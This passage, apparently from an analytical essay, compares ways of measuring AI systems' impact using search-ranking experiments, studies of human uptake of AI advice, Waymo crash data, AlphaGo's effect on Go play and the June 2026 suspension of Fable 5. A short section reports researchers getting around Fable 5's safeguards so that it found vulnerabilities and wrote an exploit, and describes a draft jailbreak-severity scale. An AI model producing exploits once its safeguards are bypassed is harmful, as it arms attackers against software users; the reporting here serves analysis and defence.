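An AI system can also affect a decision by producing nothing. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a professional follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a professional fails to act because the system gave no prompt. If a radiologist looks less carefully because the software flagged nothing, and misses a tumor they would have spotted unaided, the miss is a mediated effect of the software, even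 though it would not appear in a list of the software's recommendations.

### Rearranging the search page

Search engines influence people partly through the order of their results. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this influence without help from the search companies. They tested whether performative power, the largest average change a firm could cause by changing its algorithm, can be estimated in practice. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 volunteers used a browser extension that randomly rearranged some search pages before they appeared. It recorded the position of each click but not what people had searched for. After cleaning, the data contained 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google.

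Google's first result normally received 43% of clicks. Its share fell to 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and by 27 percentage points when the extension swapped it with the third. The top result got the most clicks on average in every arrangement. But position was not the only influence on users, because the result Google ranked first got more clicks at the top than other results did when moved there.

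The smaller swap shows that Google's performative power is at least 0.19 per search when the outcome is whether someone clicks on the result Google would have put first. The earlier study of search advertising gave a lower bound of 0.0048, about one-fortieth as large. Google can also add ads and boxes to the page. On the 3.2% of searches that brought up its box of shopping offers, a one-place demotion combined with ads and boxes cut the first result's clicks by 66%.

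Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the 66% in a thought experiment about a rival shopping site. Suppose that 80% of the site's visitors from search engines come through Google, that 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results, and that the average effect across the two positions is 80% of the 66%. Then the share of the site's search traffic that Google can influence is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

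They call this conservative, but several of the inputs are assumptions.

The volunteers were also people the researchers had contacted personally, and the changes were occasional. If Google permanently put worse results at the top, users might look further down the page or switch to another search engine. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the European Commission had to stop a similar experiment on Bing after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse.

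Google now often places an AI-written summary above its search results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to test how the summaries affect clicks. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States used the extension for up to two weeks, and it hid the summaries from one randomly chosen group. Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who could see the summary clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people who could not, a reduction of 38%. A June 2026 version of the paper put the reduction at 39.8%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

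The summaries link to their sources, but Agarwal and Sen report that those links received only about 8% of all clicks. People without summaries were just as satisfied with their searches. Many people in the experiment stopped reading at the summary, and someone who never opens the source cannot notice if the summary misreports it. The experiment does not show whether people believed the summaries or acted on them.

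### Filters and conduits

A person who stands between an AI system and its effects can stop bad advice or pass it on. To tell which they do, we need to know whether they are more likely to act on good advice than on bad advice. As with the employee who approved every payment, the overall rate at which people follow advice is not enough to tell. Suppose a system gives each of three people 10,000 pieces of advice, 500 of them bad (the figures are invented).

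| The person works as | Share of good advice followed | Share of bad advice followed | Overall uptake | Bad acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conduit | 95% | 95% | 95% | 475 |
| A filter | 95% | 10% | 91% | 50 |
| A barrier | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50 |

The conduit and the filter have almost the same overall uptake, but the conduit carries out more than nine times as many bad acts. The barrier prevents as much harm as the filter but also blocks most of the system's benefit. An assessor concerned about harm therefore needs to measure how often people act on bad advice specifically, which usually means testing people with deliberately wrong advice, as Dratsch and colleagues did.

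The least experienced radiologists were very close to conduits. They gave the suggested rating in 79.7% of cases when it was right and at most 80.2% when it was wrong, assuming that every incorrect rating matched the suggestion. The most experienced radiologists filtered the suggestions to some extent, with figures of 82.3% and at most 54.5%. The physicians in the 2024 diagnosis trial were closer to barriers, because little of the model's advantage reached their answers.

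People are best at telling good advice from bad when they can easily check it themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. A cook can taste a sauce before serving it, but a patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually has no comparable way to check the answer. Asking the system to explain its answer does not reliably help, and explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

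Knowing that a system is trying to persuade them does not stop people from being persuaded. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, participants in the open conversation recognized it as an attempt at persuasion far more often than the control group said the same of its neutral chat. The open conversation still shifted opinions ten times as much as the hidden arguments did.

What a person wants from the conversation also matters. Sharma and colleagues found more signs of actual distortion among users who treated Claude as an authority or felt emotionally attached to it. Many users with distorted beliefs had asked Claude to confirm what they already suspected, and people have little reason to check an answer they were hoping for. These findings are associations, so the same problems that made some users depend on Claude may also have made them act rashly.

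People who are willing to follow an AI system's advice may still lack the skill to carry it out. Signing a petition takes a few clicks, so a moment's agreement is enough, but the novices in the biology trial also needed laboratory skills. Willing users are therefore much closer to conduits for advice about messages, purchases and signatures than for advice that requires practical skill.

A person's role can also change as a system improves, because checking is tedious and someone who has found nothing wrong in months has good reason to do less of it. Dratsch and colleagues established their system's credibility with ten correct suggestions, while a reliable product might give a radiologist several thousand before its first serious mistake.

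## How the same systems score under each definition

In 2025, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel used their matrix to score four systems. The Go program AlphaGo got E.1, ChatGPT-3.5 without tools got E.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools got E.3, and Waymo's driverless car got E.4. These scores mostly reflect potential impact, both direct and mediated, which is one of the four readings of efficacy. ChatGPT-3.5 drops to last place if only direct impact counts, but it probably comes first if only realized impact counts, including effects through people.

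### How the published scores follow from the matrix

A score in the matrix combines an agent's environment with its level of control there. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe each system's environment, but readers mostly have to infer the level of control from the score.

| System | Environment | Implied control | Score | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Simulated | Constrained | E.1 | It can affect only the outcome of Go games |
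| ChatGPT-3.5 | Mediated | Constrained | E.2 | Its answers can influence what people think and decide |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Mainly mediated | Intermediate | E.3 | It can also act through other software |
| Waymo | Physical | Intermediate | E.4 | It causes lasting changes in traffic, with real consequences for other people |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that ChatGPT-3.5 operates at an "intermediate level of efficacy", presumably meaning that its rating, E.2, is near the middle of the whole scale. The phrase could be misread as intermediate impact in a mediated environment, which would be E.3.

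AlphaGo's score is harder to explain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit it with "complete mastery" of Go, and they define an agent's capability within an environment as its control over outcomes. A program that can beat the best human players has about as much control over a game's outcome as anything could. Comprehensive control of a simulated environment is rated E.3, two levels above AlphaGo's published score.

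AlphaGo scores E.1 because it has to follow the rules of Go and cannot change the structure of the game. This is consistent with the description of comprehensive impact, which requires an agent to reshape its environment in several respects. The score therefore separates two kinds of control, since AlphaGo has a great deal of control over whether it gets the result it is after but can change very little of its environment.

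It would be reasonable to judge a system's control either by whether rules limit it or by whether it succeeds within them, if the paper applied the same test to every system. But the paper credits Waymo's car with intermediate impact, even though the car can't change the traffic laws or move the roads and the paper calls it "constrained to the transportation domain". If rules can limit a system to constrained impact, the car belongs at E.3, level with Claude. If success within the rules is enough for intermediate impact, AlphaGo belongs at E.3, above ChatGPT-3.5. The published gap of three levels between AlphaGo and the car appears only when the paper applies a different test to each.

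Raising the car's level of control because a crash has lasting consequences and a game of Go does not would count persistence twice. Persistence is already one of the reasons a physical environment adds two points to a score and a simulated one adds none.

### What Waymo's cars have changed

Waymo has by far the best figures on realized impact of the four systems. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. But the ride count measures activity, and most of the passengers would presumably have reached their destinations anyway, in another car or on a bus.

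Crash statistics come closer to measuring impact, because they include a baseline. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It estimated that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 1,026 crashes at the human rate and about 185 for Waymo, or roughly one crash avoided for every 321,000 miles.

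The benchmark is Waymo's own, but an outside study got a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, examined four cities' records of crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per mile was 68% lower than human drivers'. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than human drivers'.

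*Rise of the machines*, the study behind these figures, also helps show where the difference comes from. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The larger reduction is in the kind of crash that the car's own driving can most easily prevent. If Waymo had simply driven on quieter roads, the two figures would probably be closer.

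A comparison per mile still assumes that people would otherwise have driven the same miles. Hubbard reports that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger. Human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares, but people who drive themselves do not. Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of the 270 million miles were empty and that nobody would have driven that half without Waymo. Human drivers would then have had about 513 injury crashes. Waymo's 185 would be 328 fewer, which is still a large benefit but less than half of the published one.

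Waymo may also have affected people who never ride in its cars. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, describes an analysis that found Los Angeles ride-hailing drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. If Waymo caused this, the effect is mediated, because passengers had to choose its cars over a human driver's. But comparing earnings before and after Waymo's arrival does not separate its effect from other changes in the city.

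### A billion users and a board game

The public figures for ChatGPT show its reach. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), OpenAI's Adam Fry said in November that 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT every week. The system that scored E.2 was the older ChatGPT-3.5, which could only write text, while the current service can also use tools. The figure therefore roughly indicates how many people a chatbot can reach, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT-3.5 did.

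Even so, the number is so large that very little uptake would have a large effect. If an answer led one user in 3,400 to act differently each week, that would be about 350,000 changed acts a week, roughly the number of rides Waymo gives in California. Some of those acts would be trivial, and others might matter more than a taxi ride.

There is far better evidence that AlphaGo influenced people, although it never gave anyone advice. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have made. Professionals made significantly better decisions after programs overtook them. They also played more moves that nobody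 had played before, and those new moves became associated with better play.

It is hard to know how much of this to credit to AlphaGo. Shin and colleagues compare play across periods, so they write only that superhuman programs "may have" led players to explore. Players could also learn from other programs, so some of the effect should be credited to Go programs as a group. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites the same study but omits their caution, crediting AlphaGo's strategies with transforming the game.

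Grading moves with a program also risks circularity, because players who copy programs will get better grades whether or not they play better. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) tested a similar measure, the gap between human moves and a program's preferred ones, on nearly a million moves. The average gap was 3.43 for players who won and 3.88 for players who lost. So the measure tracks success against human opponents, though the difference is small, at 0.084 standard deviations.

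The matrix puts each system in one column, and AlphaGo's is for systems that act in simulated environments. Its influence on how professionals think about Go therefore doesn't count towards its published score, although ChatGPT-3.5 gets E.2 for its ability to influence how people think. If AlphaGo were also scored as a system that acts through people, constrained impact would put it at E.2 too. One could even argue for E.3, since a lasting change in professional strategy resembles the new stable state that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention under intermediate impact.

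### The four systems under all four readings

The next table ranks the systems under each reading, with 1st as the highest. The potential columns cover one running copy of each system, as the published scores seem to do. The realized columns cover all copies together, because the available figures are mostly totals. "Measured" means the reason given for a rank is a measurement, but every rank is still a judgment, because crashes, edited files and changes of mind have no common unit.

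| System | Potential, direct only | Potential, direct and mediated | Realized, direct only | Realized, direct and mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1st: the car can injure or kill without anyone else acting (judgment) | 1st: the same danger, plus any influence on how others travel (judgment) | 1st: an estimated 841 fewer injury crashes (measured against a benchmark) | 2nd or 3rd: fewer crashes (measured), and perhaps less work for human drivers (judgment) |
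| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 2nd: it can edit files and operate websites (judgment) | 2nd: it can also advise its user (judgment) | 2nd: it has presumably edited many files (judgment) | 2nd or 3rd: people have also used its answers and code, to an unknown extent (judgment) |
| AlphaGo | 3rd: it can decide a game (judgment) | 4th: it can also teach players (judgment) | 3rd: it beat leading professionals (measured) | 4th: professional play improved (measured), perhaps partly because of AlphaGo (judgment) |
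| ChatGPT-3.5 | 4th: it can only write text (judgment) | 3rd: it can influence any decision a user asks about (judgment) | 4th: it had no means of acting (judgment) | 1st: the current ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users (measured), some of whom must act on its answers (judgment) |

The second column reproduces the published order, but Waymo ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 only if the assessor considers ordinary users or gives less weight to unlikely cases. At worst, one car might crash and kill several people, but the worst effect of one conversation depends on who is reading. The same chatbot, with the same tools and abilities, could give bad advice to a teenager choosing a film or to a finance minister. An assessor who counts the largest possible effect could therefore put ChatGPT-3.5 above Waymo.

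Claude's place in the last two columns is little more than a guess, because there is no baseline for what its users would have done without it. A programmer who let Claude write a function might otherwise have written much the same function an hour later.

### The two financial advisers

In the earlier example of the two financial advisers, the one that executes trades scored higher under every definition except realized impact with mediated effects included. Under that definition, the one that only recommends trades scored higher.

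That reversal disappears if impact is measured per client or per fund. The recommending adviser moved an average of $60 for each of its 100,000 clients, far less than the $200,000 that the other adviser moved for its single fund. The recommending adviser leads on realized impact only when all its clients are counted together, and even then it is behind on potential impact.

### A content recommender

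A video site's recommendation algorithm has both direct and mediated impact. It arranges the page without anyone's approval, and if autoplay is on, the next video starts without any action by the viewer. If a direct effect is one that needs no human act, the start of that video is a direct effect. Anything the viewer then buys, believes or votes for because of the video is a mediated effect.

Its scores are judgments, based on the definitions alone.

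| Reading | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Potential, direct only | Low | It can change a page and start a video |
| Potential, direct and mediated | E.2 or E.3 | It can shape what people watch, and the higher score requires substantial, lasting effects |
| Realized, direct only | Low | A great many videos started, with little effect until someone watches |
| Realized, direct and mediated | Probably high for a popular site | Small changes in what each viewer does add up across all viewers |

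The experiment with rearranged search pages gives the last score some indirect support, because the order of the results strongly affected what people clicked on. Order may affect people choosing a video more or less than people looking for a fact. The owner of a video site could find out by showing a random group of viewers a different order and tracking what they watch over the following months.

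The recommender's direct effects are about as weak as AlphaGo's, but it influences people in a much wider range of activities. It would have almost no efficacy under Dung's account, which doesn't count what viewers do, but it could rank near the top of a list of systems that have changed society.

### The models that disappeared for eighteen days

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not check users' nationality in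 real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Mythos 5 went back first to a set of US organizations.

Both products use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic describes a new safety classifier, a separate program that blocks risky requests. It does not mention retraining the model, so the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, presumably stayed the same throughout.

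| | June 9–12 | June 12–30 | From July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the underlying model could do | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| What the public could get Fable 5 to do | Whatever its safeguards allowed | Nothing | Slightly less than in June, because of the new classifier |
| New answers and actions for the public | Yes | No | Yes |
| Effects of earlier answers and actions | Beginning | Continuing | Continuing |

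An assessor measuring the potential impact of the model alone would have given it the same score on all of these dates. The score for the public service would have fallen to zero on the evening of June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so the service's potential impact fell sharply without any change to the model.

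Realized impact did not fall to zero in the same way. If Fable 5 wrote a program for someone on June 11, the program could still have been running on June 20. Realized impact accumulates, so a suspension can prevent new effects without erasing earlier ones.

The baseline matters here as well. The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit. If the baseline is what people could do with other models, the suspension took away none of the capacity described in the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, which doesn't cover any tasks outside the report that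 Fable 5 could do and the other models could not.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also rank differently depending on what is counted. One copy of Mythos 5 could do more damage in a cyberattack because it faces fewer obstacles. But all copies of Fable 5 together have probably had a larger effect on the world, because the public can use it.

### Where the reversals come from

The choice of definition most clearly affects how AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 rank against each other. If only direct impact counts, AlphaGo ranks higher, because its moves decide a game, while ChatGPT-3.5's text has no effect until somebody acts on it. Running more copies of ChatGPT-3.5 would not close this gap, since each copy has zero direct impact. ChatGPT-3.5 ranks higher once mediated impact is included.

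Waymo comes first on potential impact, and ChatGPT probably comes first on realized impact once its effects through people count. The order changes mostly because the table scores one copy of each system in the potential columns and all copies in the realized columns. If the potential columns also covered all copies, ChatGPT could lead there too, because over a billion people might act on what it writes, while Waymo's fleet serves a limited number of cities. If the realized columns covered a single use, Waymo might well stay in front, since a ride always takes somebody somewhere and many conversations change nothing.

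Waymo can also look almost ineffective when judged by a single use. It avoids one injury crash per 321,000 miles, so the typical ride prevents no injury. Its safety benefit, like a chatbot's influence, is visible only when many uses are added together.

Some rankings hardly change between definitions. Waymo ranks above AlphaGo under every definition because its cars affect people's lives and safety, while AlphaGo affects a game and those who play it. Claude with tools ranks above a plain chatbot on both kinds of potential impact because it can write text as the chatbot can and can also act. A system that can do everything another can do has at least as much potential impact under the same conditions. The same is not guaranteed for realized impact, because a more capable system with few users can have less effect than a simple one with many.

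### Matching the reading to the purpose

A system has no effects to measure before release, so whoever approves it has to judge its potential impact. That judgment should include mediated impact, because a model without tools could still give dangerous instructions to someone able to follow them. The assessor also has to say which safeguards and permissions are in place, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would otherwise get the same score. Similarly, Waymo calls its crash data a "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to decide whether its cars are ready for the road.

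For deciding how urgently to act, expected impact is better. With several other companies, Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
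- how easily someone could obtain it

The first two concern how much harm is possible beyond what existing tools allow, and the other two concern how likely that harm is. A jailbreak that revealed a great deal but took an expert six months to use would score high on the first two and low on the other two, and the developer would have time to fix it.

A regulator monitoring a system in use needs to measure its realized impact, and to record direct and mediated effects separately because they call for different remedies. A lower spending limit may be enough if a trading agent loses money on its own trades, but it won't help clients who lose money by following the agent's advice. The regulator also needs both rates and totals, because one can rise while the other falls.

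The data for this are often poor, even for cars. *Rise of the machines* relied on coding written accounts of crashes, and it concludes that this method cannot continue as incidents increase. IIHS wants the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles to improve. Chatbots have no equivalent of the police report, since nobody has to file anything when a person follows bad advice.

The potential direct impact of one copy is the best measure for a philosopher comparing kinds of agency. It would be strange to say that ChatGPT became more of an agent because it gained 200 million weekly users in two months, as IT之家 reported, or that the model behind Fable 5 became less of one on the evening its customers lost access. This measure also ranks AlphaGo above a plain chatbot, which seems right for comparing what each can do without anyone else's help. That ranking would be a poor reason to regulate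 Go programs more strictly than chatbots.

Historians and economists who want to explain social change need to measure realized impact, including mediated effects, across all copies of a system and over a period long enough for people to adapt. Shin and colleagues could study the effect of Go programs because they had seven decades of recorded games, most of them from before the programs played well. No similar record exists of the decisions people made before they could ask a chatbot. As a result, the Go program has some of the best evidence of having changed how people think, despite having the lowest published score. There is much less evidence for the chatbot, which has over a billion weekly users.
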